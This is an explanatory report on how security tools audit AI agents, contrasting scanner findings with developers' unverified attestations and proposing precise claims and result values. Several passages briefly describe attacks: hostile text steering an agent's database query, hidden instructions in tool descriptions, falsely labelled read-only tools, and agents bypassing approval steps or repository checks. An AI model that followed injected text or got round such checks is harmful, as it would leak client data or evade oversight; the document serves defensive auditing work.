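# Attestation-based security auditing of AI agents: what a developer's own report can and cannot establish

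## What is an attestation, and why would a security tool rely on one?

In the security auditing of AI agents, an attestation is a statement that developers or operators make about their own system and that the auditing tool has not verified. A tool records one when the audit depends on something that the system's files cannot show, such as whether a person really reads each outgoing email before it is sent. The attestation then appears in the audit report beside findings that the tool has verified, and it may count towards the same grade.

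An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as email, a shell (a computer's command line) or a database. A plain chatbot only answers. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) lists what agents do beyond that: they call outside tools under their own credentials, work through many steps without returning to a person, hand tasks to other agents, and read and write stored memory. The long run of unsupervised steps makes auditing harder, because each step may stay within the permissions granted while the combined result is something nobody approved.

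### What the configuration contains

An agent's static configuration consists of the files and code that describe it before it runs. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined this configuration in 3,171 public code repositories. Of these, 2,660 held assembled setups for coding agents, and the rest held collections of reusable parts. The median setup had six components.

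The simplest component is a text file of standing instructions for the model. Skills are instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts attached. Hooks are code that runs at fixed points in the agent's work, and subagent files describe helpers that the main agent can delegate to. Permission settings list the commands that the agent may run without asking. They can also list actions that it may never take or that need a person's approval first. Finally, 1,063 of the setups declared servers that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside applications, where they can fetch data or take actions. Each declaration tells the agent's software which server program to start.

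Small details in these files matter. The entry `Bash(python:*)` lets an agent run any Python program without asking, and 67 setups granted roughly that much access. Another 260 setups, a quarter of those with MCP servers, named a server package without fixing its version, so the same unchanged file could later fetch different code. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the `allowed-tools` field of a skill looks like a restriction, but it approves the listed tools in advance and leaves the others available. These rates describe public repositories, many of which advertise agent tooling, and may not hold for a company's private email agent, though the kinds of component are more likely to carry over.

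### From files to a grade

A scanner is a program that reads the configuration and looks for weaknesses. It runs a list of checks, each of which tests whether one control is present or working. A control is a safeguard meant to prevent, limit or reveal harm, such as an approval step or a log.

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that sorts files by type and passes them to four specialised readers. These trace untrusted input through Python code, search for passwords and keys, parse MCP settings, and look for excessive system privileges. A rule engine then maps the results onto 57 rules, removes duplicates and gives each finding a confidence value. Findings at 0.92 or above become BLOCK, those from 0.60 become WARN and those from 0.30 become INFO; the tool suppresses the rest as likely false alarms. The scanner did well on a benchmark of 42 known vulnerabilities,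 finding 40 and raising six false alarms, but Zhang and colleagues built that benchmark themselves.

Agent Audit stops at the sorted list. A grade goes further by reducing a tool's findings to a single letter or number for the whole system. In one static assessment, the tool from *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) gave a score of 42.5 out of 100, where higher means riskier, and the label MEDIUM.

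In the same work, a deliberately vulnerable test server written in JavaScript scored 0.0 in the static pass because the tool's support for that language was too limited to find anything. It scored 60.7 in the dynamic pass, which examines a server as it runs. The zero meant that the tool had no evidence, but it looked the same as a clean result. A report should therefore show each grade with its coverage, meaning the share of relevant checks for which there is evidence.

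### Why the tool has to ask

Better parsing would have fixed that zero, but it would not help with every check. Kapner and colleagues distinguish whether a declaration exists in a file, what it means to the agent's software, and whether an actual deployment exercises it. Scanning settles whether the declaration exists, and documentation helps with its meaning, but their study did not measure what happens in deployment. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of when someone could catch an agent's failure, likewise notes that a static audit of one configuration cannot cover some concerns in published security standards.

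*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) uses an example constructed for teaching to show what an agent's configuration can and cannot establish. In the example, a firm's document agent is allowed to read one folder and send email, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". The agent's tool list permits email to any domain and includes an approval step. An auditor can learn from this what the agent could do, but not whether a person approved every email it sent in March, because a configuration contains no record of emails sent.

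When a tool can't answer a question from the files it reads, it can drop the question, mark it as unknown, or ask somebody who might know. Asking is easy, and the developer often does know. If the tool drops the question, the audit covers only what is in the files, and a firm whose staff read every message looks the same as a firm whose staff click "approve" without looking. But the person who knows the answer usually also wants a good grade, which may bias what they report.

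In an invented example modelled on the case from Zhao and colleagues, a document agent reads one client folder and sends email. A scanner applies ten equally weighted checks to it. Six can be checked from the files, and of these four pass and two fail. The other four require answers from the developer, who says yes to each.

| | Check | Where the answer comes from | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | File access stops at the one client folder | Files | Pass |
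| 2 | The files contain no passwords or access keys | Files | Pass |
| 3 | No setting gives advance approval to arbitrary commands | Files | Pass |
| 4 | The email tool has an approval step | Files | Pass |
| 5 | The email tool accepts only listed recipient domains | Files | Fail |
| 6 | Every MCP server package has a fixed version | Files | Fail |
| 7 | A person approves every external email | Developer | "Yes" |
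| 8 | The log of the agent's actions is complete | Developer | "Yes" |
| 9 | The system in production matches the files scanned | Developer | "Yes" |
| 10 | Someone has tested the shut-off procedure | Developer | "Yes" |

Checks 4 and 7 sound alike, but check 4 concerns a setting that a scanner can find, while check 7 concerns what people do when the approval request appears and whether any email bypasses it. Check 7 also matters more than its one-tenth weight suggests. Because check 5 fails, the agent can email any address, and the person approving may be all that stops a client's documents from going to the wrong one.

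### Four things called "attestation"

The developer's four answers are attestations. Software engineers, hardware designers and accountants use the word for other things, most of them stronger, so a reader who sees "attested" in a security report could reasonably assume one of those meanings.

An attestation can be an unverified statement by the developer, who is the party under audit. For example, the developer ticks "yes" beside "a person approves every external email". If the tool keeps a reliable record, the tick proves that somebody gave this answer on this date, but not that the approvals happen.

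Questionnaires of this kind already exist for agents. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* has seven questions, including whether users can oversee actions on critical systems, whether the agent keeps a clear record of what it does, and whether anyone has tested it against prompt injection (text planted to make an agent break its rules). It then sorts the safeguards into "mitigations in place" and "mitigations that need consideration". Google presents the result as informational and does not collect the answers. That seems a sensible use of unverified answers, since someone who answers carelessly mostly misleads themselves. When the same answers feed into a grade that a customer reads, careless answers can mislead the customer too.

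This unverified statement is the subject of everything that follows, and from here on the bare word "attestation" means only this.

An attestation is a signed statement about software. The signer is whoever holds a particular cryptographic key, often an automated build service. in-toto, an open-source project, provides a specification for claims about how someone produced a piece of software. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for securing the software supply chain, breaks such a claim into parts. The subject identifies an exact file, usually by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The predicate contains the information about that file, and the envelope contains the message and its signature. For example, a build service might attest that it produced the file with a given hash from a given version of the source code.

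A valid signature shows that the holder of the key made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement can still be false. According to SLSA, the signature only denotes who created the attestation. A developer could write "a person approves every external email" into the predicate for the agent's software package and sign it. A customer would then know for certain who made the claim, but still not know whether anyone approves the emails.

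In **hardware-backed remote attestation**, the attestation comes from a protected component inside a machine. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the general scheme for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical specifications for the internet. The machine under examination, the attester, produces evidence about its own state. A verifier compares that evidence with known-good values and passes a result to the relying party, which decides whether to trust the machine.

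The evidence builds up in layers. When a computer starts, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before the bootloader runs. The bootloader then measures the operating system kernel, and the chain can continue up to an application. Because each layer measures the next, the evidence about a program does not normally come from the program itself, whereas the developer in the ten-check example vouches for itself. No layer sits beneath the bottom one to measure it, so there the verifier relies on somebody else's word, typically the manufacturer's.

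If the hardware is sound and the manufacturer honest, remote attestation shows which code and configuration a machine loaded, for example "this server started the kernel with this hash". It does not show whether that code is any good, and Birkholz and colleagues themselves speak of a good state "for some value of 'good'". Remote attestation is relevant to check 9, whether production matches the files, but it cannot show that a person read an email. This report always calls the hardware kind "remote attestation" to distinguish it from the other kind.

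In an accountant's attestation engagement, by contrast, the "attester" is the independent practitioner who does the checking. The PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, a standard of the US regulator for company auditors, calls the party under examination the "responsible party" and what it states about itself an "assertion". The practitioner must work from suitable criteria, gather evidence, keep an independent mind and not take over the responsible party's role. In these terms, the developer in the example has made an assertion, but no one has attested to it.

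How much the accountant's report proves depends on the type of engagement, as the Journal of Accountancy's *New possibilities when performing attestation services* (2022) explains. An examination gives reasonable assurance and ends in an opinion. A review involves less work and gives limited assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out specified steps and reports the findings without giving an opinion. For example, after an examination, an accountant might report that in her opinion the firm followed its written email-approval policy throughout March. Her opinion covers only that policy and that month, and reasonable assurance is less than certainty.

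The Journal of Accountancy also describes a fictional day care centre whose owner wants a report to show to regulators and parents. Her management has no reasonable basis for its own assertion, so the accountant can offer neither an examination nor an assertion-based review, and the centre accepts agreed-upon procedures instead. Management must have its own grounds before the accountant can begin either of those, and the accountant's work does not substitute for them. Anyone can answer yes to Google's questionnaire without first having such grounds.

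The report from a finished engagement keeps management's claims separate from the auditor's. ANS's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers a technology company's security controls from August 2024 to July 2025, under a common framework for examining service providers. Section 1 is the assertion of the company's management, and Section 2 is the independent auditor's report. The four yeses in the example correspond only to Section 1, and they are weaker than that assertion because they name no period and no criteria.

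## What can a scanner read from the files, and what must it ask?

Agent Audit, the scanner described above, relies almost entirely on static analysis, which means examining a program without running it. The paper describes the scanner in enough detail to follow one piece of code through it.

### One piece of code, step by step

Suppose the document agent in the ten-check example has a tool called `find_client`. The language model supplies a client's name, and the tool's Python code pastes it into a database query and runs it. If the model took the name from a document an attacker wrote, the "name" could be worded to change the query to return every client's record.

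Zhang and colleagues' scanner first looks for the labels that programmers put on functions the model can call, and it recognises 12 patterns of label. A finding inside a labelled function starts with a confidence of 0.90, compared with 0.55 in ordinary code, because the function's input comes from a model that may have read hostile text.

The scanner then traces how data moves through the code, which security researchers call taint analysis. It treats the function's parameters, replies from the model and data from web requests as untrusted. It maps how values pass from one variable to the next and searches for a path from an untrusted value to a dangerous function, such as one that runs text as code, starts a system command or queries a database. `find_client` contains such a path, so the scanner reports it.

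If the scanner finds code that cleans the value on the way, it multiplies the confidence by 0.20. For `find_client` that gives 0.18, which is below the 0.30 needed to appear in the report, unless another adjustment raises it. Lowering the confidence makes sense when the cleaning works, for example when the code sends the name separately from the query so that the database can't run it as a command. But the scanner also counts a call to `isinstance()` as cleaning, and that only checks that a value has the expected type. A malicious string would pass a check for a string, so the report could omit a real flaw.

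The scanner also traces only within each function. If `find_client` passed the name to a helper that ran the query, the scanner would not connect the two. It might still flag the helper alone, but from the lower starting point of 0.55, so the finding would be informational.

Other parts of the scanner need no tracing. To find passwords and keys, it compares text with more than 40 known patterns, then discards matches whose characters are so regular that they look like placeholders. It assigns lower confidence to keys in test and example files. It also parses MCP settings in nine formats, looking for servers that can access too much of the disk, come from unverified sources, or lack authentication or a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach). A separate component looks for excessive system privileges, such as a rule that lets a program run administrator commands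 without a password.

The output gives the location of each finding, either a file and line or a place in the settings. A developer can read it in a terminal or pass it to other software, and can set the tool to block a release when it finds something serious. One command, `inspect`, goes beyond static analysis by connecting to a running MCP server, listing its tools and searching their descriptions for hidden instructions, without calling the tools.

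### How much to trust the findings

Two measures describe a scanner's accuracy. Precision is the share of its findings that are correct, and recall is the share of the real problems that it finds. F1 combines them into one number between 0 and 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark has 22 samples containing 42 flaws. Nineteen of the flaws let an attacker inject or run code, nine concern MCP and other components, and 14 concern data or authentication. Some samples reproduce published vulnerabilities, while others copy patterns from production code or attacks on MCP settings. A finding counts as correct if it matches the right file and line. The 40 hits and six false alarms mentioned earlier give a recall of 95%, a precision of 87% and an F1 of 0.909.

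Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 of the 42 flaws, respectively, with no false alarms. The paper gives Bandit's recall as 29.7%, which is 11 out of 37, but over all 42 flaws it would be 26%. The choice of flaws explains part of the gap, since ten of them are in MCP settings, which neither tool covers.

Agent Audit's results look worse on real projects. In *AgentLens*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran it on two open-source projects, Langflow and the coding agent Aider, and checked its findings by hand. They confirmed no vulnerabilities in Langflow and three in Aider. Their own tool, which runs an agent and tries to trigger each suspected flaw, found 11 in Langflow and eight in Aider. These results should be read with some caution because the researchers were comparing a rival's tool with their own. Still, it is easy to believe one of their examples, in which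 Agent Audit reported dummy keys in test files as exposed credentials, even though it adjusts for such files.

These results are compatible with the benchmark because Zhang and colleagues tested whether the scanner finds a flawed line, while Lv and colleagues tested whether the flaw does any harm in the running agent. The model may have to choose a particular tool, pass it particular input and get past the agent's other safeguards before the flaw does harm, and the code doesn't determine what the model will choose.

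A larger scan has a similar problem. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Agent Audit produced 617 findings across six prominent open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The tool rated 269 of the findings (44%) as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. Almost two thirds of the findings concerned tool functions that accept unchecked input from the model, as `find_client` does.

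Nian and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the Agent Audit paper, treat these findings as a lower bound on how far public agent code falls short of what an audit needs. This holds only if most of the findings are real. Their appendix reports that a later version of the tool produced 680 raw findings when it scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. Automatic triage marked 615 (90%) as likely false positives, leaving 31 confirmed findings and 34 for a person to review. The false-positive rate for the six projects may be quite different, but 617 is better read as a count of alarms than of vulnerabilities.

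Most of the discarded OpenClaw findings concerned the privileges of extensions, which the scanner had read correctly. OpenClaw's developers trust extensions by design and document that choice. Whether such a privilege is a defect depends on what the developers meant to allow, which a scanner cannot determine from the privilege alone.

### Before, during and after a run

A poor audit result can come from a weak method or from a record that doesn't contain the answer, and a better scanner helps only in the first case. *CatchBench* therefore distinguishes three states of the evidence. Before a run (PRE), the auditor has only the declared configuration. During the run (LIVE), the auditor also has the steps so far, but not the outcome. After the run (POST), the auditor has the whole record.

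Before a run, the document agent's configuration shows that it has an email tool and an approval step. During a run, an auditor could see the agent draft an email to an unfamiliar address and stop it. Afterwards, a good log would show whether the email was sent and whether anyone approved it. "Did a person approve every external email in March?" is therefore a POST question.

The decisive mistake can still be hard to find with the full record, though. *CatchBench* gave language models the records of 126 failed runs, with long steps cut short, and asked which step contained that mistake. In 45% of the runs, GPT-5.5 chose the step that human annotators had marked. In later tests through a single access route, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50%.

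For the PRE state, the benchmark tests whether a scanner can spot over-privilege, meaning capabilities that an agent has but does not need for its task. It uses 1,187 configurations from six sources. The main scanner applies five simple rules to the declared capabilities and words from the task description, and flags a capability if any rule does. The baseline flags every capability without any analysis. Its recall is therefore 1.000, and its precision is the share of capabilities labeled as surplus, 0.430, which gives an F1 of 0.601.

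The five rules together had a precision of 0.511 and a recall of 0.910, for an F1 of 0.654. So nearly half of the capabilities they flagged were not surplus according to the labels. Narrower rules were more precise but missed almost all the surplus capabilities. The rule for privilege escalation, for instance, had a precision of 0.811 but found only 1% of them.

The pooled score also hides large differences between the sources:

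| Source | Configurations | How the benchmark decides what is surplus | F1, flag everything | F1, five rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, a prompt-injection benchmark | 340 | The attacker's tools count as surplus | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| Synthetic configurations | 56 | Researchers added the surplus | 0.763 | 0.842 |
| MCP servers | 144 | Two language models agree | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| SWE-agent, a coding agent | 130 | The agent did not use it in one recorded run | 0.574 | 0.570 |
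| CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents | 298 | Two language models agree | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n, a workflow tool | 219 | Two language models agree | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| All sources | 1,187 | Mixed | 0.601 | 0.654 |

The best result, 0.961, means very little because the InjecAgent configurations always list the user's tool first and the attacker's tools after it. A rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest, without reading any names, gets a perfect 1.000 on them. A scanner's score on this source may therefore reflect how the researchers assembled the data.

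The five rules get their lowest score in the table on n8n, 0.411, but they also improve most on the baseline there. Surplus capabilities are rare in n8n, so flagging everything does badly. On the MCP servers and SWE-agent, the rules score slightly below the baseline.

The labels limit what any of these scores can establish. An agent may need a capability it didn't use in one run, such as a tool for restoring a backup. Where two language models supplied the labels, a high score means agreement with those models, and their shared mistakes count as correct answers. *CatchBench* also tested a third language model, Llama 3.3 70B, as the auditor. It scored 0.695, against 0.648 for the rules, on the configurations that both had judged. Llama 3.3 70B is well behind the best current models, and a stronger one might score higher, but without labels checked by people it would be hard to tell whether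 it was right more often or just agreed more with the two labelling models.

A scanner can read all of an agent's permissions from the files. To identify over-privilege, it must also compare them with what the agent needs, which the files often describe badly or not at all. The developer usually knows what the agent is for.

### Three groups of properties

A property is **readable** if it is a fact about the files themselves, so a scanner can establish it without asking the developer. Examples are the wildcard permission `Bash(python:*)`, a password in a settings file, and a server package without a fixed version. Some readable facts take more work to extract. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) looks for loops in which an agent could repeat costly actions without an effective limit, and describes other tools that analyse workflow graphs or check whether code uses a sandbox.

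Scanners still make mistakes about properties they can read from the files, as the earlier score of zero for a vulnerable JavaScript server showed. Asking the developer is a poor fix, because the developer may not remember what is in the file.

A property is **partly readable** if the files show that a control exists but not that it works every time. For example, the files may show an approval step for outgoing email, but the agent might be able to bypass it by sending email through a shell command, or someone might start the agent with an option that turns approvals off. Lv and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in Aider, now published as CVE-2026-10174. A user's request for code could lead to a change that bypassed the checks a repository runs before accepting it, even though those checks were visible in the repository.

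When a property is partly readable from the files, the tool should read what it can and ask only about the rest. The ten-check example does this for approvals (checks 4 and 7), but for the log it only asks (check 8). Nian and colleagues point out that a static scan can show that an email tool has no structured logging where it sends a message. If the scanner finds this and the developer answers "yes, the log is complete", the finding is a reason to doubt the answer. Over-privilege is also partly readable, since the files show which permissions an agent has, but the tool must ask whether the agent needs them.

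**Unreadable** properties leave no usable trace in the files. Staff practice is one example, including whether the person who clicks "approve" has read the email and whether someone has tested the shut-off procedure (check 10). A procedure in the repository would show only that somebody wrote it.

A scanner cannot determine a remote server's behaviour from the agent's files, because the server's code is on someone else's machine and the agent's settings may contain only its address. The operator can change what the server does without any change to those files. A command like `inspect` obtains a running server's own descriptions of its tools, but this does not establish what the tools do when an agent calls them.

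Check 9 covers the production environment. The system that customers use may run an older version of the code, or get its access rights from a hosting account that the scanner never reads. If production does not match the files, all six answers that the scanner took from the files describe a different system. Check 9 carries one tenth of the weight in the example, but the other file-based results depend on it.

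### When asking is a choice of cost

"Unreadable" means only that the answer is not in the files. An auditor may still be able to find it by running a test, such as sending requests to the remote server or comparing the deployed code with the scanned code. Somebody with permission could also give the approver a wrongly addressed email to review and see whether they approve it.

The methods differ substantially in time and effort. Agent Audit scanned 22,009 lines of Python in 0.87 seconds. The tool that Lv and colleagues built took an average of 2,396 seconds (about 40 minutes) per agent, for programs of roughly 38,000 to 386,000 lines. It also needs a working copy of the agent in a safe test environment, and Lv and colleagues had security experts review the results. Asking the developer takes a few seconds and requires no working copy, test environment or expert review.

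Even so, 40 minutes is not much for an agent that handles confidential documents. A test could investigate whether `find_client` handles hostile names safely, but a tool may ask the developer instead because asking takes less work. The developer's answer may still be honest. Testing the remote server or the production system is harder to arrange because it needs access that a scanner running on a developer's laptop usually lacks, and a careless test of a live system could email a real client.

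A test today can't show what people approved in March. Only a record made at the time could, and only if it contained the right fields. Nian and colleagues allow three results when an auditor checks a rule against a log: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log is not enough to decide. They prove that the result is always undecided when the rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, no matter how many events the log holds. A log that lists every email but has no field for approval therefore can't settle check 7. Adding the field now would help with next month's emails, but for March the tool can only ask the people who were there.

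## How should the question be asked and the answer recorded?

A developer can answer honestly and still be wrong if the question is loosely worded. For example, Google's agent questionnaire asks whether the agent uses "Human-in-The-Loop (HiTL) or Human-on-The-Loop (HoTL) mechanisms" that let users oversee actions involving critical systems and sensitive data. "In the loop" usually means that the agent waits for a person's approval before it acts, and "on the loop" usually means that it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.

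Suppose the developer of the document agent answers yes to this question because the email tool has an approval step. But every Friday a scheduled job emails the client a summary of the folder, and the firm runs that job with approvals turned off because nobody is around to click "approve". The developer thinks of the summaries as notifications and forgets about them. Even a developer who remembered them could defend answering yes, because the agent does use an approval mechanism for its other emails.

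Google's tool would then list user control under "mitigations in place" and describe its benefit as giving the user "the final word" before high-consequence actions. A customer who read that would probably assume someone approves the Friday emails too.

### Justifications, declarations and hints

Google's questionnaire collects answers without reasons. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) requires more for its Best Practices badge, which software projects award themselves by reporting whether they meet each criterion on a list. A project has to meet every criterion marked MUST. It can leave a SHOULD criterion unmet if it explains why, and it only has to consider the SUGGESTED ones. For many criteria, projects must also link to evidence, and they usually add a written justification.

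OpenSSF's *agent-bom* page shows the maintainers' answers for agent-bom, a security scanner for AI infrastructure that holds the silver badge. One SHOULD criterion is a "bus factor" of two or more. The bus factor is the smallest number of people whose sudden disappearance would stall the project because nobody left knows enough to continue. The maintainers justify their answer by pointing out that three GitHub accounts have access to the project's critical assets. But one person can hold several accounts, and someone with access to the code may not understand it. Elsewhere on the page, the maintainers name a single project lead and say they are looking for co-maintainers.

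The bus factor may still be two or more, but three accounts don't prove that it is. Readers can see this only because OpenSSF publishes the justification next to the answer. An audit tool should therefore ask developers how they know whenever they answer yes.

The links are not fully reliable, because most of them lead to the current version of a file in agent-bom's own repository, which the maintainers can edit after giving the answer. One justification is easier to date. The maintainers state there that they last updated the documentation to match the code at version 0.69.0 (March 2026), so someone using a later version knows to ask again.

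A developer can also describe an agent in a declaration that other software reads. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) discusses "agent cards", which agents use to find each other and decide which agent should get a task. Its example is a weather agent with one skill, "Look up current weather conditions for cities", and the tags "weather", "temperature" and "forecast". Nothing in such a card enforces the limits it describes.

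An agent's card can be detailed enough for routing but too ambiguous for an audit. The weather agent's description covers current conditions, but the "forecast" tag suggests that it also predicts tomorrow's weather. An agent that gives forecasts and one that refuses to could both arguably match the card. Any test of an agent against its card, such as the one Red Hat's AgentTrust tool performs, has to resolve this ambiguity first. The card also lists no prohibited actions, which are often what a security check tests for.

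The smallest self-reports are the tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which let a server's developer attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The hints indicate whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. An agent's software might skip the confirmation dialog for a tool marked read-only, so a server that falsely marks a tool this way could delete the user's files without confirmation.

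For this reason, the software must treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The project's programming reference, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, adds that clients should never decide whether to use a tool based on hints from untrusted servers. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust. The project compromised by calling all the flags hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

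The protocol handles missing hints well. If a server's author leaves them out, the default is to assume that the tool can change things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. An author therefore can't make a tool look safer by omitting hints, although, according to the project, clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults. An audit tool should likewise never record a "yes" when a developer skips a question.

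### What makes a claim checkable

"A person approves every external email" is clearer than Google's question, but it can still be misunderstood. "External" might mean outside the firm's own domain or outside a larger group of companies. "Approves" might include one click for a batch of 50 emails. The present tense could describe what happened in March or just how the system is supposed to work.

Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things, and they require all four before anyone gives a verdict. Their worked example rewrites the firm's statement like this:

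| Element | Entry for the email claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Policy P-7, version 3: before the agent sends an external email with an attachment, a signed-in person must approve a permission that names the recipient and identifies the attachment by its hash |
| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm's domain, 1–31 March 2026 |
| Obtainable records and their writers | The agent's log, written by the agent; the permission log, written by the server that issues permissions; the delivery log, written by the mail gateway that every external email passes through |
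| Decision rule | The three verdicts below, applied to P-7 |

The firm now claims that the agent followed version 3 of P-7 whenever it emailed an attachment outside the firm in March. This wording clearly covers a Friday summary with an attachment. An honest developer who remembers the summaries would have to answer no.

One of the three possible verdicts is that the claim is **contradicted**, which applies if the records establish that even one email broke the policy. In the example, the agent emailed an attachment to a press address after a user confirmed it in the chat window, but the server's log contains no matching permission. This contradicts the claim only if the log is complete, because an incomplete log might omit a permission that existed.

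It is much harder to show that the claim is **supported**, because this requires evidence that the records captured every email in scope and that each email followed the policy. For another email in the example, all three logs agree on the recipient and the attachment, and the server recorded the approval before the email left. This is enough evidence for that email, but the claim about March still needs matching records for every other delivery.

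In all other cases the claim is **undecidable**, and the auditor names the missing record. For a third email, the firm lost the server's log for the relevant hour when it moved its storage. Reporting a violation would be a mistake because a person may have approved the email, but losing the log is itself a problem.

Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method, so it is unclear how well auditors would apply it. The definition still seems useful because it shows what a loose statement leaves out.

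The new claim is more precise but also narrower than the old one. It covers one month and one version of the policy, and it allows one approval for several documents going to the same recipient. It also leaves out emails without attachments, even though an agent could leak a document by pasting its text into the body of an email. But the customer can see these gaps and ask about them.

An auditable claim is one that somebody could check, but until somebody does, it is unverified and a developer's yes to it is still an attestation. If nobody recorded the approvals in March, the claim isn't auditable, however carefully it is worded, because there are no records to obtain.

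The other three questions for the developer in the ten-check example can go wrong in similar ways:

| Check | How an honest "yes" could mislead | A narrower question |
|---|---|---|
| 8. The log of the agent's actions is complete | The log covers the agent's email tool, but not emails it sends with a shell command | "Does the April log have an entry for each email that the mail gateway delivered for the agent?" |
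| 9. The system in production matches the files scanned | They matched on release day, but someone later changed a setting on the server | "Does the configuration in production today have the same hash as the scanned files?" |
| 10. Someone has tested the shut-off procedure | Someone tested it on a practice copy, or two releases ago | "When did someone last use the written procedure to stop the current release in production?" |

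Writing a precise question can show that there is no need to ask the developer. The narrower questions for checks 8 and 9, for example, are so specific that a tool with the right access could answer them. A precise question can also show that the developer doesn't know the answer, so the form has to offer "don't know" as a choice.

### A record of one answer

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed part of this problem long before AI agents. *Specification for the Open Checklist Interactive Language (OCIL) Version 2.0* (Waltermire, Scarfone and Casipe, 2011) defines a format for questionnaires that software can present and process. The questionnaire's writer fixes the wording of each question, can add step-by-step instructions for finding the answer, and decides which question follows a yes or a no. The writer can also require a supporting document, which the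 software stores with the time and the submitter's name.

OCIL distinguishes between storing a copy of a document and storing a link to it. A copy solves the problem with agent-bom's links, but it can duplicate sensitive material, which OCIL does not protect. OCIL also has no method for deciding whom to ask, and it leaves digital signatures to other software.

OSSASAI, a small open project writing a security standard for AI agents, publishes a template for a signed conformance statement. The template includes the product version, the assessor, a hash of the evidence and an expiry date. The sample statement takes effect and expires on the same day, 28 February 2026. This is presumably a mistake, but a tool should reject such dates automatically.

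The record below combines these ideas for check 7. Suppose on 1 April the firm adds an approval field to its log and starts sending the Friday summaries through the approval step. The audit tool's question on 4 May covers April's emails, both with and without attachments.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact question | "From 1 to 30 April 2026, did a signed-in member of staff approve every email that the document agent sent outside the firm's own domain, before it was sent?" |
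| Answer | Yes (the other choices were "no", "don't know" and "does not apply") |
| Respondent and role | R. Patel, office manager, who supervises the three people who approve emails |
| Basis for the answer | Read the April approval log and spoke to the three approvers |
| System version | Agent release 3.2, with the hash of its configuration files; in production throughout April |
| Date of answer | 4 May 2026 |
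| Scope | 183 emails, including the Friday summaries; mail policy version 2 |
| Evidence pointer | April approval log, written by the approval service and exported by the IT team, with the file's hash; the tool has not examined it |
| Expiry | 4 August 2026 |
| Events that void the answer | A new release or configuration; a new way for the agent to send email; a change of approvers or mail policy; discovery of an unapproved April email or a gap in the log |

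The office manager answers the question because the developer may know how the approval step works but not how staff use it. Her role and the basis for her answer help a reader judge whether she was in a position to know. The same yes would be weaker evidence if she had given "the developer told me" as her basis.

The number of emails matters because "a person approved every email" is trivially true if the agent sent none. The file's hash lets someone confirm later that they have the same log Patel read, but not that the log is accurate.

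The expiry date limits how long an answer can be used as a guide to how the agent currently runs, though a true statement about April is still true in August. Three months is a judgement call, although OSSASAI's sample also has a quarterly review. A firm that changes its agent every week would need a shorter period.

The voiding events can affect an answer in two ways. After a new release, the answer still holds for April but is unreliable for May. Finding an unapproved email from April shows that the answer was wrong from the start, so the tool should correct any report that relied on it.

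The tool can detect a new configuration by comparing hashes and then withdraw the answer automatically. It cannot detect when a temp replaces an experienced approver. The expiry date limits how long such changes can go unnoticed. OSSASAI likewise combines scheduled reviews with events that trigger a new assessment, such as a security incident.

### Why "yes" should not become "pass"

A careful record can still lose its meaning when a tool turns it into a result. OCIL allows six results: pass, fail, unknown, error, not applicable and not tested. In one of its examples, the software asks an organisation whether it has reduced the risk of theft, fraud or misuse by making sure prospective employees understand their responsibilities. If the respondent says yes, the software records PASS.

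OCIL results can then feed into a larger security checklist, which follows NIST's *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2*. XCCDF has nine result values: pass, fail, error, unknown, not applicable, not checked, not selected, informational and fixed. Waltermire and colleagues map OCIL's PASS to XCCDF's "pass", the same value used when software has read a setting directly.

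In the ten-check example, the scanner reads the agent's folder limit for check 1 and Patel says yes for check 7, but both checks would show "pass". A customer who sees only a column of results could not tell that Patel's answer came from a questionnaire. A careful reader could find this out from the detailed XCCDF result, which names the system that performed the check.

None of the nine values really fits Patel's answer. "Informational" comes closest, but XCCDF reserves it for output that isn't about compliance, and her answer is about compliance. OSSASAI has a better design, with separate fields for the status of a control and the method of verification. A tool could store "yes" in the first field and "respondent's statement" in the second, and display them as "attested: yes". If a respondent admitted to an unapproved email, the tool would display "attested: no".

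The values need to stay separate because each calls for a different next step:

- **Pass** means that the tool has checked the evidence itself and found that the control meets the check's conditions. Nobody needs to do more until the system changes.
- **Attested** means that a named person has answered and the tool hasn't verified the answer. The next step is to look at the evidence that person pointed to.
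- **Unknown** means that nobody has established the answer, perhaps because the respondent didn't know or skipped the question. The tool should ask someone else or look for a record.
- **Not applicable** means that the check doesn't concern this system, for example because the agent has no way to send email. Somebody should confirm the reason.

"Unknown" also differs from Zhao and colleagues' "undecidable", which an auditor reaches only after comparing a claim with the records. A tool that has failed to get an answer hasn't made that comparison.

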